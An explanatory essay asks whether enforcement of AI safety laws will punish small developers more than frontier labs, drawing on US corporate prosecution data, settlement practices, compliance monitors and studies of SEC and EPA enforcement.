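# Will AI safety enforcement fall hardest on small developers and spare the frontier labs?

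## What would it mean for enforcement to spare the frontier labs?

Public authorities enforce AI safety by finding, pursuing and punishing breaches of the laws on building and releasing artificial intelligence. Most of these laws are a few years old. The European Union adopted its AI Act in 2024, and California now requires companies that build the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents. California can penalise a company that fails to report, but *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) points out that the state has created no new liability for the harm an AI system does.

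Such laws might reach companies of very different sizes. Frontier labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Small developers build or adapt AI models or products with far less money, staff and computing power. An example is a ten-person start-up that retrains someone else's model to read X-rays.

Some people expect the authorities to punish small developers and go easy on the frontier labs. They base this on corporate crime in the United States, where most organisations convicted in federal court are small and many large companies settle instead. In the University of Virginia's *Law Professor’s Book Takes Government to Task for Going Easy on Corporations*, the law professor Brandon Garrett said that the largest public companies "have disproportionately received these lenient deals". His book is titled *Too Big to Jail*, a phrase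 for a company so important that the authorities cannot credibly threaten it with the penalty its conduct calls for.

The prediction that enforcement will spare the frontier labs is still too vague to test. A lab might escape because the law does not apply to it, because nobody finds out what it did, or because its fine is too small to matter, and each would leave different evidence.

### Six stages at which size can matter

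Large and small companies can differ in whether a law covers them, whether their breaches are discovered, whether the authorities open a case, how the case ends, how large the penalty is relative to their resources, and whether anyone checks that they carry out promised reforms.

Differences in coverage often favour small developers. Some AI laws apply only to models trained with more than a set amount of computing power, so a developer whose models all fall below that threshold cannot break these laws. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes that governments raise the threshold over time so that it covers only a few frontier systems.

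Violations at frontier labs could be harder or easier to detect than those at small developers. Labs do much of their riskiest work on models that no outsider has seen. *The Conscience Fallacy* reports that METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, argues that testing shortly before release comes too late, because risk arises earlier, during development and internal use. Yet a lab has a large staff who might talk to a regulator, journalists who follow it closely and, in California, a legal duty to report. A small developer attracts less notice, unless it publishes its model for anyone to download and test.

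Officials then choose which known breaches to pursue. A small company is easier to take on and may give in early, but pursuing a famous one sets a better example for others. When prosecutors charge one company over misconduct common in its industry, other firms are likely to correct their own conduct immediately, according to the Department of Justice's *Principles of Federal Prosecution Of Business Organizations*, which US federal prosecutors follow in deciding whether to charge a company. For federal crimes, these choices leave a record. US attorneys must report on virtually every matter that an agency refers to them, including those they close without a prosecution, as TRAC's *How Are the Annual Counts Determined?* explains. Breaches that no agency refers are not recorded this way.

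A $10 million fine takes half a year's revenue from a company that earns $20 million a year, but less than five hours' revenue from one that earns $20 billion. To deter a breach, the fine must also exceed what the company gains from it, allowing for the chance that the company isn't caught. If the authorities catch one breach in four and a company gains $10 million from each, the fine must be more than $40 million to make breaches unprofitable on average. Some small companies, however, are judgment-proof, meaning that they cannot pay the fine or damages a court could order, so a large penalty collects very little from them.

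Last comes follow-up. A company that settles usually promises to change something, and the promise is worth little if nobody looks.

### How a US corporate case can end

The terms used for settlements come from American criminal law, under which a company is liable for a crime that an employee commits on the job and at least partly for the company's benefit. The company need not have profited, and a written policy against the conduct is not an automatic defence. Because liability is so broad, much depends on what the prosecutor chooses to do. The Department of Justice sets no presumption for or against charging a company and gives prosecutors eleven factors to weigh, including the seriousness of the offence, how widespread it was within the firm, the firm's record and its cooperation.

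Size is not on the list, but it can still matter indirectly. Convicting a larger company usually has greater collateral consequences, because it harms more workers, customers and others who did nothing wrong. A rich company can also afford a better compliance programme. The department adds, however, that almost every conviction hurts some innocent people, and that this alone is no reason not to prosecute.

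Suppose a company called Brindle sells an AI model to federal agencies. To win a contract, two of its managers falsely certify that staff have run safety tests.

Prosecutors may charge Brindle and take it to trial. If the jury convicts, a judge sets a fine and perhaps orders restitution and probation. The agencies may also bar Brindle from government contracts, which is called debarment. For a company that depends on such contracts, this could hurt more than the fine.

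Public Citizen's *Soft on Corporate Crime* observes that a prosecution more often ends in a guilty plea. Brindle then avoids a trial but still has a conviction. Prosecutors should generally insist on a plea to the most serious offence they can readily prove, and put enough facts on the record to stop the company from claiming innocence later. Because Brindle defrauded the government, prosecutors may not give up an agency's right to debar it as part of the deal.

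Under a deferred prosecution agreement (DPA), prosecutors file charges but agree to drop them later if Brindle meets certain conditions, often over two or three years. Brindle accepts a statement of what it did, pays a penalty, helps investigators build a case against the two managers and sets up a proper testing programme. It avoids a conviction if it complies, but prosecutors can go ahead with the charges if it materially breaks the agreement. A judge has to approve the delay but does little else. In GAO's *Corporate Crime* (2009), a study by the audit office of the US Congress, the judges who answered questions generally reported no involvement in the process.

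A non-prosecution agreement (NPA) is much the same bargain, except that prosecutors file nothing in court. Brindle still pays, cooperates or reforms in return. The Manhattan Institute's *Justice Out of the Shadows* treats the two kinds of agreement as different in form rather than substance.

Prosecutors can also decline to charge. They may ask nothing of Brindle in return, or they may require the company to give up what it gained. The law firm Gibson Dunn's *Corporate Resolutions 2025 Year-End Update* (2026) places a declination with that condition between an ordinary declination and an NPA.

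Which of these Brindle gets depends heavily on what it does after discovering the fraud. In March 2026 the Department of Justice announced its first policy for all corporate criminal cases except antitrust, set out in its *Voluntary Self Disclosure and Monitor Selection Policies*. If Brindle voluntarily reports the false certificate, cooperates fully and fixes the problem, prosecutors will decline to charge it unless there are aggravating circumstances, though it must still hand over its gains and compensate victims. If it doesn't qualify for that but has cooperated and fixed the problem, it will normally get an NPA of less than three years and a fine 50 to 75 per cent below the bottom of the range in the federal sentencing guidelines. If it refuses to cooperate, prosecutors can decide the form of the case and the size of the penalty. An earlier version, the *Criminal Division Corporate Enforcement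 and Voluntary Self-Disclosure Policy*, listed aggravating circumstances such as severe harm, misconduct throughout the company, or a similar case in the previous five years.

Under the department's principles, a disclosure is voluntary only if the company had no existing obligation to make it, such as under a regulation or contract. A lab that must report a safety incident by law may therefore earn no credit for reporting it, while a small developer the law doesn't cover could.

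The last possibility is a civil consent order. A regulator or a state attorney general sues Brindle, or threatens to, and the two sides agree on terms that a court or agency makes binding. Brindle pays a civil penalty and accepts obligations, often without admitting anything, and faces further penalties if it disobeys. AI safety statutes rely on civil penalties, and no prosecutor could have convicted the company under a purely civil law, so settling such a case doesn't spare it a conviction, as a civil settlement can appear to do in a criminal investigation.

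None of these endings should protect the two managers. Federal prosecutors are not allowed to give individuals immunity as part of a company's deal, except in extraordinary circumstances or under special programmes such as antitrust leniency.

A guilty plea, a DPA or an NPA may also come with a monitor, an outsider who checks that the company carries out its promised reforms. Matthew Galeotti, then head of the Justice Department's Criminal Division, set out the procedure in his *Memorandum on Selection of Monitors in Criminal Division Matters* (2025). Brindle would propose three to five candidates and say which it preferred. Prosecutors would interview them all and recommend one to a committee. Nobody who had worked for Brindle in the past two years could serve, and Brindle would have to promise not to hire the monitor for at least two years afterwards. It would also pay the monitor, within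 a budget that the government approves. The monitor would check whether Brindle runs the new safety tests, report to prosecutors and alert them if Brindle withheld documents or access to staff.

A monitor is not meant as a punishment, and prosecutors may decide not to require one if the company has already tested its new controls or if a regulator watches it closely enough. So a large company that settles without a monitor may have received a favour, or it may have had less need for monitoring.

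Settlements have the same ambiguity. Garrett called deferred prosecution agreements (DPAs) and non-prosecution agreements (NPAs) "plea agreements by another name, without the consequences of conviction". *Non-Prosecution of Corporations* (Alexander and Lee, 2018) models the NPA as a trade in which prosecutors offer lenient terms and the company's cooperation saves them much of the work of building a case. A company will not cooperate for terms worse than it would get otherwise, so these agreements involve some leniency. A large company with good records and many lawyers may be able to offer more cooperation. That would help explain why large companies settle more often, though critics could fairly answer that the advantage still comes from being large.

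### A strong and a weak version of the prediction

The strong version of the prediction is that authorities will punish small developers more often than frontier labs for comparable breaches, and that the labs will mostly escape. The weak version is that authorities will pursue the labs, but the labs will settle on terms they can absorb. The weak version could easily be true even if the strong one is false. For example, a lab that signs a consent order every other year has not escaped enforcement, but it may treat the orders as a routine expense.

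Counting convictions cannot settle the strong version. If 1,000 small developers and five frontier labs break the same law equally often and officials treat them alike, small developers will still make up more than 99 per cent of the convictions. The comparison should instead be between the share of each group's known breaches, at a given level of seriousness, that leads to a case, and the share of those cases that leads to a penalty. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Sentenced Organizations* covers only organisations convicted of a federal offence, so it omits companies that obtained a deferred prosecution agreement or a non-prosecution agreement. The Corporate Prosecution Registry, a database at the University of Virginia, is broader. Corporate Crime Reporter's *Jon Ashley on the Corporate Prosecution Registry* describes how it sorts cases by outcome, including acquittals, dismissals, declinations,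 agreements, pleas and trial convictions. But the registry cannot include breaches that nobody discovered.

The best evidence for the strong version would be two similar breaches, one by a small developer and one by a frontier lab, where the same authority knew about both but penalized only the small developer. Several such pairs would be hard to explain away. Cases that authorities open against labs first and that end in a real penalty would count against the strong version. Laws that exempt small developers altogether would also count against it, although exempt developers still have to obey general laws on fraud and consumer protection.

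The terms of a settlement support the weak version if the fine is trivial compared with the lab's revenue or what it earned from the breach, or if nobody verifies the reforms. The strongest support would be a lab committing the same breach again and getting another settlement. The Department of Justice disfavours successive deferred prosecution and non-prosecution agreements for one company. The weak version loses support if a settlement makes a lab delay a release, give up a profitable practice or replace the people responsible. If small developers are also treated leniently, enforcement is feeble but does not favour the labs.

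An absence of cases against frontier labs is the hardest outcome to interpret, because the labs may be obeying the law, hiding their breaches or benefiting from official restraint. Distinguishing between these explanations would require evidence from inside the companies, through audits, incident reports or whistleblowers.

### Enforcement and the cost of obeying

Much of the argument about small developers concerns the cost of compliance rather than enforcement. Even a company that never breaks a rule pays for testing, paperwork and legal advice. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* makes the optimistic case that an organisation's capacity to undergo scrutiny probably grows with its resources, so compliance would be a small part of what a frontier developer spends. Who bears the cost depends largely on whether the law regulates models or their uses. Advocates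 of rules on models argue that such rules concentrate the work on developers and leave users free. Rules on uses fall first on the businesses that deploy AI, and the Carnegie Endowment (2025) warns that these can be just as onerous as rules on models, and often much more so.

The two burdens need not fall on the same developers. Paperwork might overwhelm a small developer even if every fine under the law went to a frontier lab. A law might also exempt small developers from all its duties while its enforcers were lenient with the labs. The remedies differ too. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026), a proposal for supervising AI somewhat as central banks supervise finance, lists overreach that burdens small and open-source developers as one risk and capture of the supervisor by established companies as another. To limit overreach, it proposes duties that vary with a system's importance, and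 sandboxes where developers can experiment under supervision. To limit capture, it proposes cooling-off periods, panels with varied membership, and technical experts inside the supervising body.

A small developer that cannot afford to comply with the law is more likely to break it, and so more likely to be punished, even if officials are scrupulously fair. If small developers are punished more often for this reason, making compliance cheaper would help them more than treating the frontier labs more harshly.

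## Are large companies punished less than small ones?

Most organisations convicted in US federal courts are small. According to Public Citizen's *Prosecutions of Corporate Criminals Fell to a Record Low*, about 70 per cent of the 4,946 organisations sentenced between 1992 and 2021 had fewer than 50 employees, and about 6 per cent had 1,000 or more. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Sentenced Organization Size* shows that in fiscal year 2025 the share with fewer than 50 employees was 65.7 per cent, while the share with 1,000 or more had risen to 19.4 per cent. The courts sentenced only 110 organisations that year, and the 19.4 per cent represents 21 of the 108 whose size the commission knew.

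Companies that receive DPAs and NPAs tend to be much bigger. Public Citizen's *Enforcement Uptick* counts 14 such companies in 2023. Ten had at least 5,000 employees, and the largest, the engineering firm ABB, had over 100,000. Public Citizen campaigns against these agreements, but academic work shows the same pattern. Garrett assembled an archive of more than 2,000 federal corporate convictions and more than 300 agreements. Most of the agreements went to public companies, according to *How Should Prosecutors Punish Corporate Criminals?*, McAdams's review of Garrett's book. *The Metamorphosis of Corporate Criminal Prosecutions* (Garrett 2016) observes that the Justice Department's guidelines do not call for this, "but that is what has happened in practice".

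In 2023, courts sentenced 113 organisations, about 86 of them with 50 employees or fewer and about 14 with 1,000 or more. Between 10 and 14 large companies and at most four very small ones received agreements instead. By a rough calculation, 40 to 50 per cent of the large companies whose cases ended in a conviction or an agreement avoided conviction, compared with fewer than 5 per cent of the smallest.

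These counts omit some lenient outcomes. Garrett told Corporate Crime Reporter, in *Brandon Garrett Talks Corporate Crime*, that he knew of about two dozen agreements whose text the government had not released. The Justice Department also does not consistently disclose when it decides not to charge a company, according to Public Citizen. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how many of the companies it quietly declined to charge were large.

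### The denominator problem

Part of the explanation is that small companies outnumber large ones. The Census Bureau counts roughly six million US firms with employees, and only about one in 500 employs 1,000 or more people.

| | Fewer than 50 employees | 1,000 or more employees |
|---|---|---|
| Share of US firms with employees | about 95% | about 0.2% |
| Share of the people those firms employ | about a quarter | nearly half |
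| Share of organisations sentenced, 1992–2021 | about 70% | about 6% |
| Share of organisations sentenced, fiscal 2025 | 65.7% | 19.4% |

Large firms' share of convicted organizations was about 30 times their share of all firms in the older figures and nearly 100 times in 2025, so a large company is far more likely to be convicted than a small one. The comparison is inexact because the sentencing figures include foreign companies and non-profits, but that could not produce a gap of this size.

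A company with 50,000 employees, however, has many more people who could commit a crime on its behalf than a company with ten. If crime rises in proportion to headcount, large firms should account for nearly half of all convictions, but they account for far less. The result therefore depends on whether one divides convictions by the number of firms or the number of workers. A researcher would want to divide by the number of crimes that companies of each size commit, but nobody knows that number. This is McAdams's main objection to Garrett's book. Garrett argues that the public knows too little about corporate crime and that prosecutors are too lenient, but one cannot work out how severe the penalties should be without knowing how common corporate crime is or how often the authorities detect it. McAdams shares some of Garrett's suspicions but still recommends agnosticism.

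Large and small companies also commit different crimes. According to U.S. Sentencing Commission data, 37 per cent of the organisations sentenced in 2025 had committed environmental offences and 23 per cent had committed fraud. Most DPAs and NPAs deal with fraud and foreign bribery. Proving that a haulage firm disabled the emissions controls on its lorries takes different evidence, and poses different difficulties, from proving that a multinational bribed a minister through an agent abroad. Some of the gap in outcomes may therefore come from the type of offence rather than the size of the company.

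A fair comparison would match known breaches by seriousness, type of offence, strength of evidence, authority and period, as well as by the company's earlier offences and whether it reported itself. Matching by cooperation is harder to justify, because comparing only companies that cooperated equally would hide any advantage that large companies gain from being able to cooperate more.

### Studies that compare similar cases

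The studies that come closest to such a comparison mostly concern the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets. Like the agencies that enforce AI safety laws, it brings civil rather than criminal cases.

*Evidence from SEC Enforcement Against Broker-Dealers* (Gadinis 2012) examined SEC actions against investment banks and brokerages up to April 2007. The SEC pursued only the company, and no individual, in 40 per cent of actions involving big firms and 10 per cent of those involving smaller firms. Among defendants who had committed the same violation and done comparable harm to investors, the SEC more often took smaller firms and their employees to court, where a loss is more likely to lead to a ban from the industry, and dealt with big firms in its own administrative proceedings. Even in those proceedings, it was less likely to ban big firms and their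 employees. An earlier draft, *Is Investor Protection the Top Priority of SEC Enforcement?* (Gadinis 2009), counted firms with listed shares as big.

The 40 and 10 per cent figures are the weaker evidence, because the owner of a small brokerage may well be the person who broke the rule, and the SEC would then have little reason to pursue the firm alone. The finding on bans is more troubling, because an employee's chance of keeping a career seems to have depended partly on the employer's size. But Gadinis looked only at cases the SEC had brought, so the study cannot show whether the agency overlooked more breaches at big firms than at small ones.

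Heese (2014), in *Government Preferences and SEC Enforcement*, studied that earlier decision. The sample covers 93,207 company-years for listed companies from 1982 to 2012. In 694 of those company-years, the company misstated its accounts and the SEC took action over it. Heese matched companies in the top quarter by number of employees with companies that had fewer employees but similar assets, accounting quality, political contributions and distance from an SEC office. The chance that a given year's accounts led to SEC action was 0.5 per cent for the large employers and 1.3 per cent for the others. The large employers had worse accounting on most measures, so better accounting does not explain their lower rate.

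Heese's explanation is that voters punish politicians for job losses, and that politicians control the SEC's budget and appointments. Some further tests fit this explanation. In presidential election years, large employers were especially unlikely to face action if they were headquartered in closely fought states with many electoral votes. But Heese also expected large employers everywhere to benefit more in election years, and the data did not show this. An unmeasured difference between the matched companies could also explain the result. Heese calculates that such a difference would have to change the odds of being a large employer by a factor of more than about 1.55 to make the result statistically insignificant.

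The same study found that, among companies with similar numbers of employees, those with more assets were more likely to face SEC action. Frontier labs control enormous amounts of capital but employ far fewer people than a carmaker or a supermarket chain. If Heese's results carried over to AI, the labs' small workforces would give them little protection, and their wealth would make enforcement more likely. The results may not carry over to small developers, since every company in the sample was publicly listed and the median one had 837 employees.

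Correia (2014), in *Political connections and SEC enforcement*, found that companies with long-standing political connections, through contributions and lobbying, were less likely to face SEC action and paid lower penalties when they did. Correia began with companies that had restated their accounts between 1996 and 2006, a good starting point because a restatement usually draws the SEC's attention. As the International Business Times reported, an extra $1 million in political contributions over five years was associated with half the chance of prosecution.

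Lobbying may also delay the discovery of fraud. *Corporate Lobbying and Fraud Detection* (Yu and Yu, 2008) examines 205 large frauds that came to light between 1998 and 2004, all at companies with at least $750 million in assets. Frauds at companies that lobbied went undetected for 711 days on average, compared with 594 days at companies that did not. The difference is only marginally significant (p = 0.10), though it grows to about 300 days after adjusting for size, industry and market value relative to book value. Regulators were the first to detect 12 per cent of the frauds at lobbying companies and 19 per cent at the rest, but this difference is based on few cases because regulators caught only 34 of the 205 frauds. The sample also excludes frauds that were never detected.

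A company that lobbies may simply have better lawyers or more complicated accounts, which would produce the same correlations without any favouritism. *Corporate Political Connections and Favorable Environmental Regulatory Enforcement*, a study of how the US Environmental Protection Agency enforces the Clean Air Act, avoids much of this problem by comparing companies whose favoured candidates narrowly won with companies whose candidates narrowly lost. Luck largely decides such close elections, so the two groups should otherwise be alike. They emitted similar amounts of pollution and the agency investigated them equally often, but it took fewer enforcement actions against the companies whose candidates had won and imposed lower penalties on them. Freeman News' *New study shows politically connected firms receive preferential treatment from EPA* adds that the advantage was greater for companies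 that employed many people in the politician's home state, which fits Heese's account.

The benefit appears to extend to individuals. *Negation of Sanctions*, a study of executives whom the government accused of fraud, links each additional $10,000 in annual political contributions to 53 fewer days barred from serving as a director or officer.

Some evidence points away from favouritism. Before any enforcement, SEC staff review companies' filings and send letters with questions about them. *Is the SEC captured?* (Heese, Khan and Ramanna, 2017) found that politically connected companies were more likely to be reviewed, and that their reviews covered more issues and involved more senior staff. An agency controlled by the companies it regulates would be unlikely to do this. But officials could ask a powerful company difficult questions and still hesitate to penalise it.

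Leniency toward large companies can also fade. In the CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Assessing the SEC's Role As Enforcer Against Financial Misconduct*, Chuan Chen, Yanrong Jia, Xiumin Martin and Bernardo Silveira write that the SEC became tougher on them after Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, following the Enron scandal. They estimate that most of the variation in how the SEC treats companies comes from its own priorities, and that the variation would fall by 75 per cent if the SEC attached the same costs to misconduct and to enforcement at every company. But they also find that a single schedule of penalties for all companies would make enforcement more expensive and hardly reduce misconduct. Unequal treatment may therefore be a sensible use of limited resources.

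The studies make it likely that US regulators have gone easier on some powerful companies than on comparable ones. They provide less evidence about the effect of size itself, because the advantage seems to have come from having many employees, making political contributions or lobbying, and most companies in both groups were already substantial.

### Charges against individuals

A company can agree to pay a fine while the people responsible go free. *The Corporate Criminal as Scapegoat* (Garrett, 2015) found that prosecutors charged individuals in connection with 104 (34 per cent) of the 306 companies that signed deferred prosecution or non-prosecution agreements between 2001 and 2014. They charged 414 people, most of them middle managers, and about 15 per cent of those cases ended in acquittal or dismissal. By comparison, 62 per cent of cases against organisations sentenced in fiscal 2025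 involved at least one separately indicted individual, according to the U.S. Sentencing Commission.

The gap between 34 and 62 per cent probably overstates the effect of size. One figure covers 14 years and the other a single year more than a decade later. In 2015, between those periods, the Justice Department told companies that they would earn no credit for cooperating unless they identified everyone involved, which may have raised the share for settlements too. Responsibility is also easier to trace at a very small company, where the owner's crime and the company's are often the same act. Owners made up 23 per cent of the individuals charged alongside organisations in 2025. At a large company, one employee may design a scheme, another approve it and a third carry it out without understanding it, and prosecutors depend on the company's own investigation to learn who did what.

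Gadinis's figures are more useful here because they compare firms in one industry under one regulator. In these figures, big firms also settled more often without any individual facing action. Binance is one exception. When the cryptocurrency exchange pleaded guilty in 2023 and agreed to pay $4.3 billion, its founder and chief executive, Changpeng Zhao, also pleaded guilty.

Individuals in corporate cases also seem to fare better once they reach court. Werle's *Prosecuting Corporate Crime when Firms Are Too Big to Jail* reports that they go to jail less often than people who face similar charges in other cases, although those who are jailed serve longer sentences on average.

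### Large companies pay the largest fines

Large companies pay far more in absolute terms. Haugh and McCartney's *DPA Discounts* puts the average payment under a DPA or NPA in 2021 at about $142 million, against about $11 million for organisations that were convicted. The largest cases now also end in guilty pleas. Gibson Dunn counts six DPAs and NPAs with criminal penalties and forfeiture of $1 billion or more from 2009 to 2020, but every case of that size since 2022 has involved a guilty plea. In 2025 guilty pleas brought in $3.1 billion, 2.4 times as much as DPAs, NPAs and declinations with repayment of gains. These guilty pleas are some of the best evidence against the idea that a large enough company can always pay to avoid a conviction.

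Boeing avoided a conviction in a case that followed two crashes in which hundreds of people died. It had agreed to plead guilty, but the judge rejected the plea agreement. The company then received a non-prosecution agreement, according to Bloomberg Government's *Close the Sentencing Guideline Gap for Corporate Convictions*.

Even large fines may be small relative to the offence. Haugh and McCartney examined 55 settlements of foreign-bribery cases since 2011. In 44 of them, the company paid less than the bottom of the range in the federal sentencing guidelines, and the average discount was 24 per cent. In 16, the penalty was below even the guidelines' starting figure, which usually reflects what the company gained from the bribes.

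The fine for the telecoms company VimpelCom shows how an organisation's size affects the calculation. The starting figure was $523 million. The guidelines raise the fine when senior staff of a large organisation take part in the crime, which lifted the bottom of VimpelCom's range to $837 million. For an organisation with fewer than ten employees and otherwise identical facts, the bottom would have been about $314 million. After a discount, VimpelCom paid $460 million. The guidelines are thus harsher on large companies, but the discount cancelled most of the difference in this case.

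That does not prove VimpelCom made a net gain. As McAdams points out, companies often pay regulators, foreign governments and victims on top of the criminal fine, and deterrence depends on the total. Haugh and McCartney did not find that bigger companies received bigger discounts, but nearly all the companies in their sample were large, so they could not compare them properly with small ones. In *Todd Haugh on Deferred Prosecution Discounts*, Corporate Crime Reporter asked Haugh whether the department is more lenient with major corporations, and he answered, "I don't have the data."

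According to the U.S. Sentencing Commission, the median fine for organisations sentenced in 2025 was $500,000, and courts reduced the fines of 21 per cent of these organisations because they could not pay in full. Even a small fine is a severe punishment if it takes all the money a company can spare.

European data-protection law is a closer comparison to AI because it covers software companies of every size. Regulators can fine a company up to 4 per cent of its worldwide annual revenue, or €20 million if that is higher. The largest fines have gone to the largest companies. Ireland's regulator fined Meta €1.2 billion in 2023 and TikTok €530 million in 2025, and Luxembourg's regulator fined Amazon €746 million in 2021. Regulators have also issued many fines of a few thousand euros to small businesses, particularly in Spain. These cases count heavily against the strong version of the prediction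 but are compatible with the weak one. Meta's fine was about 1 per cent of its annual revenue, the same proportion as a €3,000 fine for a shop with annual revenue of €300,000.

### Abacus and HSBC

People who believe that the authorities favour large companies often cite two banks. In May 2012 the Manhattan district attorney indicted Abacus Federal Savings Bank, a small family-owned bank in New York's Chinatown. Prosecutors alleged that its staff had falsified mortgage applications and that the bank had sold the loans to Fannie Mae, the government-backed mortgage company. Abacus had discovered fraud by a loan officer in 2009, dismissed him and informed its regulator. It refused to plead guilty, and in June 2015, after a trial of about four months, a jury acquitted it of every charge. The family said the defence had cost about $10 million.

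In December 2012 HSBC, one of the largest banks in the world, admitted that it had broken US sanctions and failed to maintain proper controls against money laundering. Drug traffickers had laundered at least $881 million through it. HSBC paid about $1.9 billion and accepted a monitor under a five-year federal deferred prosecution agreement. Prosecutors charged none of its employees over the laundering. The Manhattan district attorney, whose office had indicted Abacus about six months earlier, signed a separate deferred prosecution agreement with HSBC over the sanctions violations.

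The contrast is striking, and harder to dismiss because the same office was involved in both cases. But the banks were accused of different offences, and HSBC admitted what it had done, while Abacus fought the charges and was acquitted. The harm to Abacus came from the prosecution itself.

More importantly, people cite these two cases because they contrast so sharply, but other pairs would suggest the opposite. In 2018 Transport Logistics International, a Maryland company that arranged shipments of nuclear material, received a deferred prosecution agreement for foreign bribery. It paid only $2 million because prosecutors accepted that a larger penalty could put it out of business. In 2024 the American arm of Toronto-Dominion Bank pleaded guilty to conspiring to launder money and paid the Justice Department about $1.8 billion.

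## Do settlements and monitors change how large companies behave?

A lenient settlement could serve the public better than a conviction if it stopped the company from offending again. Prosecutors defend DPAs and NPAs largely for this reason, so the reforms a company promises matter as much as the fine it pays.

### What a company promises

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* with Boeing, signed in January 2021 after two crashes of the company's 737 MAX, has fairly typical terms. Boeing accepted a written statement of what its employees had done and promised never to contradict it in public. It agreed to cooperate with investigators, to report any evidence of further fraud against regulators or airlines, and to run a compliance programme with training, a confidential reporting channel, discipline and regular testing. For three years it had to meet prosecutors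 at least once a quarter and send them at least three written reports. At the end, its chief executive and chief financial officer had to certify that it had disclosed everything it should have, and a false certificate could be a crime.

Prosecutors could extend the agreement by up to a year or end it early, and they alone decided whether Boeing had broken it. If they found a breach, Boeing had 30 days to explain itself. Prosecutors could then charge the company and use its admissions as evidence. The agreement also left other agencies and foreign authorities free to act.

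### How a monitor works

The Justice Department adopted its first rules on choosing monitors in 2008, after an embarrassing appointment. The US attorney in New Jersey, Chris Christie, had picked a former attorney general, John Ashcroft, to monitor a maker of artificial hips and knees, for fees estimated at $28 million to $52 million. When the GAO studied monitors in 2009, roughly half had once worked for the Justice Department. Companies complained to the GAO about the cost and breadth of the monitors' work, and some did not know who at the department could settle a dispute. Galeotti's 2025 memorandum added a cap on hourly rates and required the company, the monitor and prosecutors to meet at least twice a year.

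A monitor begins by drafting a work plan, and prosecutors comment on it. The monitor then reads internal documents, visits a sample of sites, interviews staff and tests the company's controls. The company may withhold confidential communications with its lawyers. The company must normally adopt each of the monitor's recommendations or propose another way to achieve the same result. The monitor reports to both the company and the prosecutors, but takes evidence of a crime directly to the prosecutors.

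The monitor is in an odd position because the company pays it and it reports to the government, but it is neither the company's lawyer nor the government's agent. The law professor Veronica Root Martinez examined this problem in *The Monitor-"Client" Relationship* (2014). A company that confides in its monitor cannot count on the protection it would have with its own lawyer, so it has a reason to tell the monitor less.

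The public rarely sees the results of monitorships. In Boeing's agreement, the U.S. Department of Justice gave the usual reasons for keeping reports secret: they contain business information, and publishing them could discourage cooperation and hamper investigations. In *Public Reporting of Monitorship Outcomes* (2023), Root Martinez argues for publishing at least some information about how monitorships turn out. The secrecy also prevents anyone outside the department from properly comparing companies that had monitors with similar companies that did not, so there is little direct evidence that monitors work.

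In *Corporate Governance Regulation through Nonprosecution* (2017), Jennifer Arlen and Marcel Kahan argue that a large enough fine normally gives a company reason to police itself, and that the company knows better than a prosecutor how to do it. In their theory, reforms imposed by prosecutors make sense when managers profit personally from misconduct, or from not looking for it, and shareholders cannot restrain them, because a fine then falls on the shareholders while the managers carry on as before. By this test, prosecutors demand reforms from too many companies, but a monitor is worth having at a company whose leaders are not accountable to anyone.

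### How often companies reoffend

The drug company Pfizer is the standard example of reform that failed. A 2015 review of Garrett's book in The New York Review of Books traced its record. In 2002, after a subsidiary had paid bribes to promote one of its drugs, Pfizer signed a deferred prosecution agreement and promised to watch for illegal marketing. Further cases of illegal marketing followed in 2004, 2007 and 2009, and each time the company promised a stronger compliance programme. The 2009 settlement cost it $2.3 billion. In 2012 it settled again, over bribes to officials in four countries. The review found no prosecutions of individuals in these cases.

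Pfizer is an extreme case, but other large companies have also reoffended. By Public Citizen's count, about 15 per cent of the agreements with large companies went to repeat offenders. In 2021 the department estimated that between 10 and 20 per cent of significant corporate criminal settlements involved a company that had settled with it before.

These rates are hard to judge without knowing how often convicted companies reoffend. A company with 100,000 employees will probably break some law again whatever it has signed, and the second offence may come from a different division, decades later. When Boeing signed its agreement in 2021, its record included a conviction from 1989 and an NPA from 2006, both over military or government contracts rather than airliners. But the counts miss repeat offences that nobody discovered. The GAO found in 2009 that the department had no measure of whether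 its agreements reduced corporate crime, and recommended that it develop one.

Gibson Dunn has counted 709 deferred prosecution agreements, non-prosecution agreements and public declinations since 2000, and only a handful have ended in a publicly declared breach. UBS, the Swiss bank, pleaded guilty in 2015 after prosecutors cancelled its agreement over the rigging of interest rates. Ericsson, the Swedish telecoms company, pleaded guilty in 2023 because it had withheld evidence it had agreed to disclose under a bribery settlement. The threat of prosecution is therefore real, but the small number of declared breaches could mean either that most companies comply or that prosecutors do not look very hard.

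Whether the agreements are lenient also depends on what would have happened without them. *The evolution of corporate criminal settlements*, by Alexander and Mark Cohen, identified 486 settlements between federal prosecutors and public companies from 1997 to 2011, of which 157 were DPAs or NPAs and 329 were guilty pleas. Agreements spread after 2003, and pleas increased too from 2007, which suggests that agreements did not simply replace pleas. Some companies that signed agreements might otherwise have faced only a civil case or no case at all, and for them the agreements extended the reach of criminal law. The study also found that subsidiaries obtained agreements less often than their parent companies. A large group can sometimes let a subsidiary be convicted instead of the parent, as Pfizer did.

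*The Effect of Deferred Prosecution Agreements on Firm Performance* (De Franco, Small and Wahid, 2019) compared 109 companies that had signed agreements with 496 that the government had prosecuted. After three years, the companies that had signed agreements had market-adjusted shareholder returns 21.4 percentage points lower than the prosecuted companies. Their sales growth was 11.2 points lower and their employee growth 11.0 points lower.

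Prosecutors often justify an agreement as a way to protect innocent workers and shareholders, and these results count against that justification. But the study is a preliminary draft, and prosecutors do not offer agreements at random, so the companies that received them may have been in worse trouble to begin with. A falling share price also does not show whether a company has stopped breaking the law, since the price might fall because the company has given up a profitable crime.

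### The case for settling

A trial of a large company can take years and end in acquittal. A settlement brings money and reforms sooner, and the company's own lawyers do much of the investigating. Courts can order a convicted company to improve its compliance programme as a condition of probation, but the law caps the fine, and courts have less freedom to design the other terms than a settlement allows. Boeing's 2021 agreement came to $2.5 billion, about five times the largest fine the law allowed for the offence. That comparison makes the agreement look tougher than it was, because $1.77 billion was compensation for airlines, and payments Boeing had already made to them counted towards it.

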